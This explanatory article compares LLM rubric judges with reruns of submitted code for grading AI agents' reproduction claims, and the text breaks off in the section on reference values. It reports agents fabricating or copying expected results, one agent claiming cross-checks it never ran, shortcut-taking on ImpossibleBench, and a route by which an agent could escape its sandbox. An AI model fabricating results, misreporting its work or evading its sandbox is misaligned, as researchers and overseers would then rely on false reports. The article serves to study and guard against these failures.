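# Grading reproduction claims: LLM judges with rubrics versus rerunning the work

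## What a reproduction claim is and how it can be graded

A reproduction claim is an AI agent's statement that its work regenerates specified results of a published paper. An agent is a large language model (LLM) that uses tools to write files, run programs and read their output, often for hours without human intervention. The results are mostly numbers, such as the accuracy of a classifier or a survival rate in a cancer registry. The claim comes with a submission, which consists of the agent's code, scripts, logs, output files and write-up. Agents produce submissions much faster than experts can check them, so people have looked for ways to automate the decision about whether a claim holds. One way is to have an LLM check the submission against a list of criteria, and another is to rerun the code and check the results.

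### What the agent starts from

Reproduction from the paper alone means that the agent writes the code from scratch. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets thirty such tasks in physics. The agent reads a published paper, implements its numerical method and delivers files of numbers, which a grader compares with the output of an implementation written by physicists. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets similar tasks for machine-learning papers and asks for a single script that regenerates all the results.

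In reproduction from released code, the agent runs the code and makes any needed repairs, which can be most of the work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the data and code behind 54 papers without fixing the usual defects, such as missing software packages and file paths that exist only on the original author's computer. Some tasks fall in between. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) supplied twenty cancer studies and the registry data, and the agent wrote the analysis code itself.

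Success rates depend heavily on what the agent is given. The best agent on PRBench averaged 34% on a weighted score, while the best agent in the social science test got 93.4% of its tasks right. Much of that gap probably comes from the social science agents having the released code, which specifies choices that a paper leaves open. But the two tests also differ in fields, models and scoring, and Alizadeh and colleagues kept only social science tasks whose results were identical in three manual runs, apart from ten deliberate exceptions.

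The words "reproduce" and "replicate" don't reliably show which kind of work an author means. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of the two words in 2020. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), "reproduced" means that an independent group got the same result using the author's artifacts, and "replicated" means that the group used artifacts it developed independently. The survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) notes that the swap brought computing into line with the US National Academies, but usage still varies. Starace and colleagues use "replicate" for work from scratch and "reproduce" for the grader's run of the finished script, while Qiu and colleagues call work from scratch "reproduction". *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which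 studies released code, follows the current ACM wording. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared definitions from six contexts and found them incompatible with one another. The longer phrases "from the paper alone" and "from released code" are clumsy but avoid this ambiguity.

### Reading and rerunning

A rubric is a list or tree of weighted criteria for scoring a submission. In a tree, each leaf is a pass-or-fail requirement, such as using the learning rate given in the paper. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the root's score is the grade. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the submission and decides whether it meets each criterion. In code-only grading, the judge reads the code without anyone running it.

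In a rerun, the grader executes the submitted code separately from the agent's own session. The grader does this in a clean environment, meaning a fresh machine or container, so that the code cannot rely on files or software packages the agent did not submit. The grader then compares the output with a reference value, which is a trusted result for the same experiment. Wang and colleagues, for example, had five people measure each reference value. Training the same model twice seldom gives exactly the same result, so a new result counts as a match if it falls within a range around the reference value, called the compatibility interval.

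The width of that range matters. Liu and colleagues count a number as reproduced if it is within 5% of the published one. For an accuracy of 91.2%, this rule would accept anything from about 86.6% to 95.8%, which could easily include the scores of both a paper's new method and the older methods it claims to beat.

Checking a software bug fix is easier than grading a reproduction by either method, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains. A bug fix is checked on a fixed version of the code, using tests that people wrote beforehand and the agent cannot edit, whereas a reproduction is compared with a number in a table from the original paper. Whether 0.91 is correct depends on how the authors split the data, which random seed they used, how they prepared the inputs and how they defined the metric. The original paper may leave some of this out, and it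 contains no test that would catch a wrong implementation whose result happens to be close to the reported number.

A grader makes a false accept when it credits a claim that does not hold, and a false reject when it refuses credit to one that does. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines the corresponding rates as the share of incorrect answers that the checker accepts and the share of correct answers that it rejects. Suppose 40 of 100 claims hold. A grader that credits 15 of the other 60 has a false-accept rate of 25%, and if it refuses 4 of the 40 that hold, its false-reject rate is 10%. Either rate means little alone, because a grader that refuses every claim has a false-accept rate of 0%.

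Kiyani and colleagues use both rates to assess a "weak" check, which takes few resources, against a "strong" check, which takes many and which they treat as authoritative. The rerun only imperfectly fits the role of the strong check, with the LLM judge as the weak one, because they also list running code among the weak checks, on the ground that it typically certifies only a narrow aspect of the output.

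### One submission and two graders

Suppose a paper describes a small classifier that sorts photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased, and reports 91.2% accuracy on test images. An agent working only from the paper submits a tidy repository with a file that defines the network, a training script, a results table that lists 91.2%, and a two-page write-up. The training script imports a data-loading module that isn't in the repository, so it fails with an error as soon as anyone runs it.

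These files could have two explanations. The module may be elsewhere on the agent's machine, in which case the script did train a network and measure 91.2%. Or the script may never have run, and the agent may have copied the figure from the paper. The figure would then be a fabricated result, meaning a reported value that the claimed experiment did not produce.

Suppose the rubric has ten points: two for the network's architecture, two for the data split, one for the training settings, two for a completed training run and three for an accuracy close to 91.2%. A judge that reads the code finds that the architecture, split and settings match the paper. Code-only grading uses only those three criteria, so the submission gets full marks. A judge that also accepts the results table and the write-up as evidence may award all ten points. It might detect the missing module, but no criterion covers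 it.

The grader who reruns the work copies the repository to a fresh machine and runs the script, which stops with the import error. The run produces no accuracy figure to compare, so the claim fails. It gets the same grade as an empty folder would, even if the repository is missing only one small file.

PaperBench combines a rerun with a judge, and shows the judge different files for different criteria. For a criterion about code, the judge sees the source files but not the rerun's log. For one about a result, it sees the log and any files the rerun created or changed, but not the source code. Under that rule, the classifier would keep its five points for code and lose the other five. The agent's own results table would earn nothing, because the rerun did not produce it.

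| Method | What the grader sees | Outcome for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Code-only grading | Source code | 5 of 5 points |
| Judge reads the whole submission, no rerun | Source code, results table, write-up | Up to 10 of 10 points |
| Rerun, output compared with a reference value | Error log, no output | Fail |
| Rerun, then judge with rubric | Source code for the code criteria, error log for the rest | 5 of 10 points |

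All four outcomes describe the same files. Five points out of ten is a defensible measure of how far the agent got. Starace and colleagues include criteria about code for that purpose, so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. But the score is a wrong answer to whether the submission regenerates the paper's result.

### Targets that nobody can reach

Published results are often unreachable targets, meaning that no honest attempt can regenerate them with the materials and resources at hand. The paper's 91.2%, assumed reachable so far, could be unreachable for several reasons. The leaf photographs may have disappeared from the web, or training may need more computing power than the grader allows. The paper may not say which photographs made up the test set, so that different reasonable choices give different accuracies. The figure may also be a typo for a measured accuracy of 92.1%.

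These problems are not rare. In a study by Wang and colleagues, people tried to reproduce 1,463 published measurements from 36 machine-learning papers with released code. For 12.5% of the measurements, the code ran but gave an incompatible number. For another 12.7%, missing files, software conflicts or defects in the code blocked the run, and for 4.4% the obstacle was computing capacity or restricted access. In total, close to 30% could not be reproduced, even though the researchers had already excluded papers that had unavailable materials or needed too much compute. A mismatch does not prove the published number wrong, but an agent given the same target is unlikely to match it.

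Missing data was the main cause of failure in the cancer studies. Liu and colleagues attributed 59.8% of the 420 claims their agent failed to reproduce to data issues, 11.2% to papers that did not fully specify the analysis, and 6.7% to unavailable software. Only 11.4% were the agent's own errors. Some of the data losses are permanent. The registry removed Detroit from its main releases in 2022, and researchers can no longer reconstruct certain older patient groups exactly from current releases.

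Published numbers are also sometimes wrong. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) reports 20 inconsistencies between papers and their released materials, in 13 papers (57% of those examined). Five were errors in copying numbers by hand, and in nine the public code or data differed from what the authors had used. The original authors confirmed 14 of the 16 cases put to them. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, which covers 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals, reports a different kind of error. More than 85% of the results were fully computationally reproducible, but about a quarter of the studies contained coding errors. An agent that runs a faulty script can reproduce the published number, while one that correctly follows the paper's description may not. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) traces the largest share of its agents' divergences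 to such mismatches between paper and code. It also notes that agents sometimes reproduce an underspecified result because their guesses happen to match the authors' choices.

When a result cannot be reproduced from the available materials, an agent should say so. Alizadeh and colleagues tested for this with ten tasks that lacked the necessary data or code, and both of their agents, Claude Code and Codex, recognised all ten. When the researchers added the published paper to the materials, the share of correct diagnoses fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but an agent that works from the paper alone can always see the published numbers. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is an extreme version of this test. Its programming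 tasks have tests that contradict the instructions, so any agent that passes must have taken a shortcut.

### The score and what it stands for

An unreachable target makes the score a worse measure of reproduction. If the leaf photographs are gone, an agent that says so gets at most the five points for code, while an agent that writes a made-up 91.2% into a table gets ten if the judge accepts tables without checking them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider problem as producing the forms of research without preserving its substance.

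PRBench's best agent scored 92% for delivering the required files but 21% for the accuracy of the data in them. Accuracy carries 60% of the weight, but it supplied only 12.6 of the agent's 34 points; the rest came from code, understanding of the method and completeness. No agent scored above 90% on every dimension on any task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that reported cross-checking its analysis of two historical texts against catalogues of 30 and 14 passages. The code it had run contained no such catalogues, only scores that the agent had assigned itself. The LLM judge gave it full marks on every dimension. This single case was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

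Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure ever higher is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. If large discrepancies are common enough, the top-scoring items are increasingly those with the largest discrepancies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to cases where the discrepancy depends on the goal itself. Neither paper deals with reproduction, but a fabricated result is a very large discrepancy that takes almost no effort to produce. The danger therefore grows when developers train agents against a judge's score or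 keep the best-scoring of many attempts. Rerunning the work has the same problem, since a one-line script can print 91.2%.

The dispute over the two methods centers on a few questions. Can a judge tell working code from broken code by reading it? Starace and colleagues, who built an LLM judge, hold that in practice nobody can fully determine whether code is correct without running it, but a judge might still be right often enough to be useful. How does work that does not function earn credit, and how much should it get? Does a matching number show that the agent ran the experiment, or only that it knew the answer? How much hardware, money and time does rerunning take, and what should a grader do when an experiment is too expensive to repeat?

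## The case for grading against a rubric with an LLM judge

A machine-learning paper usually makes several claims. It might introduce a training method, compare it with four older methods on three datasets, and then remove parts of the method one at a time to see which matter. An agent working from the paper alone has to build all of this, and it may get most of it right but fail on one experiment. Comparing one output with one reference value would miss most of that work. A rubric breaks the reproduction into parts that a grader can check separately, and an LLM judge makes it practical to check hundreds of them.

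### Why comparing numbers is not enough

Many results involve more than one number. For example, one requirement in PaperBench is that removing a component of a forecasting method lowers its average score for every model, dataset and training setup. To check that, a grader has to find the right rows in whatever tables the agent produced, match them to the conditions in the paper and compare them in pairs. PRBench avoids this problem by specifying the output files, but PaperBench leaves their layout to the agent, and Starace and colleagues conclude that a program cannot grade such output.

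An all-or-nothing grade also hides most of the differences between agents. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a set of 93 reproduction tasks from several scientific fields, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on average but passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. Across all the models tested, the averages were 49% for partial credit and 9% for full reproductions. If the grader recorded only full reproductions, most models would score close to zero and a developer could hardly tell which was improving. Partial scores also show which stages of the work are weakest. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% for modeling, 69% for execution and 53% for validation. However, the gap between 49% and 9% shows that an agent can earn about half the credit on average and still fully reproduce few papers.

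Human grading is also slow. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt at one paper, and they carried out 646 runs for their results. At twelve hours per run, the figure they use to estimate the cost of human grading, experts would have needed more than 7,700 hours. Later projects grade on a similar scale. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) ran each agent eight times on every task and scored all the attempts with one rubric judge, which would be infeasible with human graders.

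### How PaperBench builds a score

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is still the main worked example of this approach. It covers 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning chose for special presentation. Starace and colleagues favored papers that an agent could plausibly reproduce, leaving out work that needed several machines, closed-source models or new data from human participants. They then contacted 42 authors, of whom 20 agreed to help. Agents may not look at the authors' code and never see the rubric.

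Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors corrected and approved it. This took many tens of hours per paper. The author also clarified points the paper left open, which fills some of the gaps that make published results hard to reproduce. These clarifications went into an addendum for the agent and, in some cases, a second one that only the judge sees. The drafters split requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 leaves, or about 416 per paper.

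A rubric has three kinds of leaf, and the rubric for one paper, on forecasting what a language model will forget, includes all three. One code development leaf requires the agent to have written code that generates and grades predictions on a certain test set. One execution leaf requires the evaluation to have run on every listed configuration and recorded its scores. One result match leaf requires the scores to show the pattern the paper reports. PaperBench runs the submission in a clean environment before the judge considers the last two kinds.

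| Kind of leaf | Number | Share of all leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | 3,674 | 44% |
| Execution | 4,076 | 49% |
| Result match | 566 | 7% |

Result match leaves make up 7% of the total count, but their share of the grade depends on the weights along each leaf's path to the root. One paper, on neural networks that solve physics equations, accounts for 1,815 of the execution leaves, yet it affects the benchmark's average no more than any other paper does. The share of result match leaves also varies by paper, from about 1% in that paper's rubric to 41% in another.

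Each leaf scores 1 or 0. A parent whose n children have scores s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ then gets:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each node's weight reflects its importance relative to its siblings, not its difficulty. A leaf's contribution to the final score is its share of its parent's weight, multiplied by the parent's share of the grandparent's weight, and so on to the top.

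Suppose the rubric for the leaf-photograph classifier is now a tree with three branches. The judge passes all the leaf nodes that grade code, but nothing runs because of the missing module.

| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Kind | Share of final score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and network (2) | Network architecture (1) | Code development | 13.3% | Pass |
| | Data split (1) | Code development | 13.3% | Pass |
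| | Training settings (1) | Code development | 13.3% | Pass |
| Training (1) | Training loop written (1) | Code development | 10% | Pass |
| | Training completed (1) | Execution | 10% | Fail |
| Accuracy (2) | Evaluation code written (1) | Code development | 10% | Pass |
| | Evaluation completed (1) | Execution | 10% | Fail |
| | Accuracy close to 91.2% (2) | Result match | 20% | Fail |

The three branches score 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The root's score is (2 × 1 + 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4) / 5 = 3/5, or 60%. The result match leaf is one of eight leaves (12.5%) but accounts for 20% of the score.

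Sixty percent is a high score for a program that stops immediately with an error, and it depends on a judgment about weights. If the accuracy branch had a weight of 4 instead of 2, the same files would score 50%. Starace and colleagues accept that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid. They also note that the order of the children roughly reflects which steps depend on which, but nothing in the tree specifies the prerequisites of a given leaf. The formula therefore only adds up credit, and a failure to run doesn't cancel the credit given for the code.

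The scores from the original release are out of date. In the main test, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 reached 26.6%, while people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts. LLM Stats' *PaperBench Leaderboard* lists only one model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 63.5%. It doesn't show whether that figure is for the full benchmark or for the variant that grades code alone, where scores are much higher, so it can't safely be read as a tripling of the 2025 result. PaperBenchX is a better guide to what current models can do, although its tasks are different.

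### What the judge does with each leaf

The judge grades each leaf separately. It uses source code to grade code development and execution leaves, and the rerun's output to grade result match leaves. If all the eligible files fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the judge gets all of them. Otherwise it ranks the file names by relevance to the leaf and reads only the top ten files, or fewer if those don't fit, so it won't see a defect in a lower-ranked file.

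The prompt then includes the paper, which the judge must treat as the ground truth, along with the addenda, the selected files and the script that is supposed to regenerate the results. For execution and result match leaves, it also includes the log of the rerun. It lists some of the preceding criteria for context and ends with the one criterion to grade. The judge must first describe what a correct solution would look like, then compare the files with that description, and only then give a verdict of 1 or 0 with its reasons. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the verdict and a short explanation from this answer.

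An advantage of this procedure over an overall impression of the repository is that every point in the final score traces back to a written reason about a narrow question. A person who doubts the score can therefore check the leaves that matter most, in 15 minutes or less each. But because each leaf is graded alone, the verdicts can contradict one another. The judge may decide on one leaf that the evaluation code is missing and on another that the evaluation ran.

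Evidence also supports the yes-or-no format. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls such criteria "atomic" because the grader decides only whether something holds, not how much. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades long research reports written by AI agents, tried both formats. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, judges agreed with people at 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The middle level apparently added ambiguity without making the grades more informative.

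### How well the judge agrees with people

Starace and colleagues tested their judge on a separate dataset, JudgeEval. They took partial reproductions of five papers, some written from scratch and some made by modifying the original authors' code, and people graded each one leaf by leaf. The human verdicts count as the truth. The judge then graded the same leaves, and the comparison uses three measures:

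- Precision is the share of the leaves the judge passed that really deserved to pass.
- Recall is the share of the leaves deserving to pass that the judge passed.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high.

The earlier grader judged 100 claims, of which 40 held. It wrongly credited 15 and wrongly refused 4, so it accepted 51 claims, 36 of them correctly. Its precision is 36/51, or 0.71, its recall is 36/40, or 0.90, and its F1 is 0.79.

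The PaperBench judge, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an average F1 of 0.83 across the papers. Random verdicts scored 0.49, so the judge closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing and perfect agreement. The larger o1 scored 0.84 at more than ten times the price. Starace and colleagues call the o3-mini judge a reasonable stand-in for a human one. They concede that it is less accurate than an expert and can give different verdicts on the same files, and that nobody had yet tested it on submissions designed to fool it.

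Whether 0.83 is good enough depends on what the score is for. The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it got about one leaf in six wrong. Even random errors don't cancel out over hundreds of leaves, because they pull every score toward 50%. Suppose all leaves have equal weight and the judge errs on 17% of them, whether or not they deserve to pass. A submission that deserves 20% then gets 0.83 × 20 + 0.17 × 80, or about 30%, and one that deserves 90% gets about 76%. The two submissions stay in the same order, so the scores can still be useful for comparing agents even when they are misleading as absolute measures. Real errors are unlikely to be spread this evenly, and a judge that is lenient toward one agent's style of code would upset the order too.

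Newer judges seem to do somewhat better. *SA-Bench* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to score how faithfully a reproduced repository follows each claim in its paper, with five possible scores per claim. Human reviewers checked 200 of these scores and agreed with about 87%. Most disagreements were over whether a core mechanism was incomplete or missing, the sort of borderline judgment that yes-or-no criteria are supposed to remove. However, the reviewers were checking scores the judge had already given, and people tend to agree with a verdict more readily when they see it before reaching their own.

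A rubric written in advance can capture what experts later find important. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested this on open research problems, which are harder to grade than reproductions because they have no published answer. The rubrics were finished before the scientists saw any AI-written paper, yet they matched the judgments the scientists made after reading one and covered nearly all the weaknesses the scientists raised. Agreement fell to 69% for overall quality and impact. This matters less for a reproduction claim, which is about whether certain results were reproduced, not whether the research was worth doing.

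### The answer key and the judge's intelligence

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) argues that an inexpensive model should be able to grade well if it has a good rubric. In its experiment, six configurations of two inexpensive models answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and the same six then graded all the answers three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences between the judges explained 0.2%. Setting a model to reason harder raised the scores its own answers received by up to 0.143 of full marks, but changed the scores it gave as a judge by at most 0.006. Judges from the most capable tier of models gave nearly the same scores as the inexpensive ones.

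Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for twelve of the questions. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, so at a value of 1 the judges would be interchangeable. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and about the same, 0.888, when Lin deleted the detailed criteria and kept only the official answer. When Lin deleted the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.628, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and the judges' reasoning effort began to matter. Grading suffered most on questions that a judge could check only against the official answer. On a mathematics question, which the judges could solve themselves, they separated good answers from bad ones as well as before.

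This is encouraging for rubric grading in general, but a reproduction rubric contains only part of an answer key. For a result match leaf, the key is the published finding. For a code development leaf, the judge has the paper's description of the method and perhaps a note from the author, and must work out whether an implementation fits. That is closer to Lin's condition without the official answer. JudgeEval is consistent with this. With the same rubrics, F1 ranged from 0.59 for GPT-4o mini to 0.84 for o1, so the choice of judge mattered a good deal. Some of that spread may reflect GPT-4o mini's weakness, since Lin's cheap judges were much more recent models. No human graded the exam answers, so Lin's judges could agree closely and still share a mistake.

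Lin had the judges grade an empty answer sheet, which got zero all 432 times, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 0.990. A reproduction benchmark could easily run the same check with an empty repository and one known to work.

### Rubrics written by models

The effort of writing rubrics limits this approach. OpenAI's team spent months working with authors to write rubrics for twenty papers, and a grader who receives a claim about any other paper has no rubric. Starace and colleagues tried having models write rubrics, and found that the models of the time were good at summarizing papers but couldn't produce a reliable rubric from start to finish.

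Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, used newer methods to test whether LLMs can write these rubrics. They turned reproduction rubrics into plain checklists and had two models write their own versions under four sets of conditions. They compared the generated rubrics with the reference ones by the similarity of their criteria and by the scores they produced for the same submissions. With the best method, agreement on scores came close to a human baseline, but the similarity of the criteria improved less. The generated rubrics also tended to split requirements too finely, produce high scores, and adapt poorly to the paper's field.

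A generated rubric can show good agreement and still inflate scores, because agreement here is measured by correlation. If the rubric gave every submission 20 points too many, the correlation would still be perfect. That hardly matters for ranking agents, but it leads to false accepts when the judge has to decide whether a particular claim holds. The correlations also rest on few data points, about five repositories per paper according to a summary of the method by Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*.

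Skalnes and colleagues have a more basic objection to such comparisons, which is that two rubrics can rank existing answers alike and still reward different things. Their test is to change an answer and watch both rubrics. They took 105 health questions for which physicians had written rubrics, and had three models generate rubrics for the same questions. Another model then edited each answer, as lightly as possible, until it met every criterion in the generated rubric. The measure is how far the expert rubric moved:

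transfer = (expert criteria met after the edit − expert criteria met before) / expert criteria not met before

If an answer at first missed four expert criteria and the edit produced a net gain of one, the transfer is 25%. Transfer was 11% for rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and indistinguishable from zero for those written by the other two models. When the model instead rewrote answers to fail the generated rubric, the answers lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met. So a generated rubric was good for detecting that an answer had become worse, but nearly useless as a target for improving it. The test used health advice, which is very different from research code, and nobody seems to have repeated it on reproductions. If the result carries over, an agent trained to satisfy a generated rubric would score higher without getting much closer to what an expert would accept.

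Comparing the wording of generated and expert criteria is inconclusive because it is hard to say when two criteria are the same. When Skalnes and colleagues changed the definition of a match, the measured overlap between generated and expert rubrics fell from about 0.5 to 0.1. *RubricBench* (2026) also compares the two kinds of rubric, and its automatic matcher agreed with human experts at a rate of 0.79 on a sample of 200 criteria.

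Generated rubrics also vary from one attempt to the next. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three rubrics for each of a set of programming tasks, using the same instructions each time. The rubrics looked alike, with about ten criteria each and almost the same division of weight between categories. Yet scores for the same code varied across rubrics with a standard deviation of 0.081, about four times the variation from having the judge repeat its work with a single rubric (0.020). Averaging repeated scores from the judge, a common remedy for noisy grading, would reduce only the smaller source of variation. Code that scores 0.60 under one rubric could easily score 0.50 or 0.70 under the next. Benchmark designers can manage this by using the same rubric for all agents or averaging over several. Someone who has to accept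 or reject a single reproduction claim would need to generate several rubrics and see whether the verdict changes.

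## The case for rerunning the work and checking its outputs

A grader judging a single reproduction claim can avoid most of the difficulties with rubrics by running the submitted code. The claim is about what happens when that code runs, so a run tests it directly. The grader doesn't have to decide whether a missing file matters or how much weight to give a criterion, and a persuasive write-up doesn't affect the result.

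PaperBench (Starace et al.) accepts much of this argument. It counts a result as replicated only if the submission regenerates it in a fresh setup. It notes that a rubric could consist entirely of result match leaves, because matching the results is what replication means. In theory, the paper adds, a rubric could also consist entirely of code development leaves, because correct code would run and give the right results, but in practice nobody can be sure the code is correct without running it.

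Running the code can also expose a silent failure, in which code finishes without an error message but computes the wrong thing or nothing. Wang and colleagues found one in the code released with a paper on shrinking neural networks. The data-loading code gave all 10,000 test images the same label. An agent that ran the code as released got a loss (a measure of error) of 8.898, while the paper reports 2.303. With the labels corrected, the loss was 2.288. Comparing the losses makes it obvious that something is wrong, even though a reader could easily overlook the bug in the loading code.

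### The steps of a rerun

PaperBench's reproduction step is a good example of the procedure, which begins when the agent's session ends.

1. The grader copies the submission to a fresh virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. PaperBench's machine has one A10 graphics processor.
2. The grader runs a single script, reproduce.sh, which the agent must place in the main folder. A submission that lacks it scores zero on all execution and result match leaves.
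3. A time limit stops the script if it runs too long. Starace and colleagues set the limit at 12 hours.
4. The machine saves a log of the run, which shows how far the script got if it fails.
5. The grader separates new results from old ones. For result match leaves, the judge receives only data files with a modification time later than the start of the run.
6. The grader compares the new results with the paper's findings or with reference values.

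The timestamp rule in step 5 excludes the leaf classifier's ready-made results table, but a script could still satisfy the rule by writing invented numbers into a new table. The rule also selects text files likely to contain tables, so a real result that the script saves only as an image may never reach the judge.

The agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, far below the limit. That is very short for papers that involve training neural networks, probably because the agents of early 2025 completed so little of the work. Starace and colleagues expect that future submissions may need more than 12 hours to run.

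### What an agent can leave behind

The UK AI Security Institute maintains a version of the benchmark by Starace and colleagues in a public collection called Inspect Evals. This version at first ran reproduce.sh in the same sandbox, or isolated software environment, where the agent had worked. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench Scoring Design* explains that the script might then accidentally depend on packages the agent had installed system-wide, on files outside the submission folder, or on environment variables, which are settings that programs read from the system they run on.

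Any of these could let the leaf classifier's script run in the old sandbox but fail on any other machine. The agent might have saved the missing data-loading module in another folder that Python also searches, installed an image library by hand and forgotten to add it to the script, or set a variable that tells the script where to find the photographs. In each case the agent may well have done the experiment honestly, but the submission doesn't regenerate the result, so accepting it would be a false accept.

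The institute later changed its version to match the design by Starace and colleagues. One task now runs the agent and archives its submission. A separate task unpacks the archive in a fresh sandbox, runs the script and passes the results to the judge. Inspect Evals does not report how many scores changed, so it is hard to say how often leftovers affect a grade.

Moving the files can itself cause failures. The archive leaves out any file larger than 10 megabytes, so the script has to train or download large models again during the rerun. But this limit would also remove a 50-megabyte dataset that the agent had prepared properly. The grader should tell agents about such limits in advance, or some of the failures will be false rejects.

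Agents also benefit from testing their script on a clean machine before they submit it. The original PaperBench setup lets them start fresh containers to do this. The institute removed that option because the same access would let an agent escape its sandbox and send commands to the host computer.

### Why results differ

Suppose that the script runs and reports an accuracy of 78.4%, while the reference value is 80%. The difference could come from a mistake or from chance. Wang and colleagues, who built a benchmark called ReproBridge-Bench around this problem, describe a measured result Y as

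Y = μ + D + ε

Here μ (mu) is the average result that the specified experiment would give over many faithful runs. D is the shift caused by departing from the specified experiment, for example by using the wrong learning rate. The last term, ε (epsilon), is random variation that averages to zero, such as the effect of a network's random starting weights. The published number is also a single observation, so it may differ from μ too.

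Repeating a run reduces the effect of ε but does nothing about D. The average squared error makes this clear:

average of (Y − μ)² = (average of D)² + variance of D + average of ε²

If a bug always lowers accuracy by 5 points and the random variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average squared error is 5² + 1² = 26. Averaging five runs of the same faulty code reduces it only to 25.2. One of the agents in the study added up four distances instead of averaging them, as the experiment required, and reported 60 when the answer was 15. Repeating that calculation would not have brought the result any closer to 15.

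### How wide the interval should be

The compatibility interval has to allow for ε while still detecting a large D. For each reference value, Wang and colleagues take the results of five human-verified runs, with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, and accept a new result if it lies within

x̄ ± the larger of t × s × √(1 + 1/5) and 1% of x̄

The number t comes from Student's t distribution, which is used because five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. For a 95% interval, t is about 2.78. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the variation in the new result, and the 1/5 accounts for the uncertainty in the mean of the five old results.

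Suppose five people run an experiment and get 78.6, 79.8, 80.0, 80.2 and 81.4. The mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 1, so the interval extends 2.78 × 1 × 1.095, or about 3.04, in each direction. Any result from about 77.0 to 83.0 counts as a match, so the earlier 78.4 passes. A result of 84 fails, even though a higher accuracy is better, because the test is whether the agent got the same result.

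This is a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the next result. It is wider than the more familiar confidence interval, which is meant to contain the true mean. The confidence interval here would run from 78.8 to 81.2. If the true mean is 80 and the true standard deviation is 1, a grader who used the confidence interval by mistake would reject about a fifth of faithful runs.

The 1% minimum matters when the reference runs barely differ. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.1, the first part of the formula would allow only 0.3 points on each side, so the minimum would set the interval at 79.2 to 80.8. The minimum applies to 197 of the benchmark's tasks.

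More reference runs make the interval narrower, as the same formula shows for a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Reference runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0 to 85.0 |
| 5 | 77.0 to 83.0 |
| 10 | 77.6 to 82.4 |
| 20 | 77.9 to 82.1 |

Even with unlimited runs, the interval would be about 78 to 82, because the new result would still vary. Going from three runs to five removes much of the width beyond that, and further runs help less.

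An interval of this kind catches large mistakes but often misses small ones. If 80 and 1 are again the true values, a bug that lowers accuracy by 5 points goes undetected about 2.5% of the time, and one that lowers it by 2 points about 85% of the time. Like the 5% margin in the cancer studies, the interval can therefore be too wide to distinguish a new method from older ones. A grader who cares about the improvement should run both methods and check the difference between their scores as well as each score.

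### Where the reference values come from

ReproBridge-Bench tests reproduction from released code, with 1,029 tasks from 36 papers. Wang and colleagues began with 742 "Spotlight" papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of these, 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. They drew 50 of the 241 at random and excluded 14, including four that depended on closed models. Each task is to reproduce one number that a paper reports for its own method in a main table. In 631 tasks the agent must carry out the full procedure, and in the other 398 it may evaluate a model that the original authors already trained.

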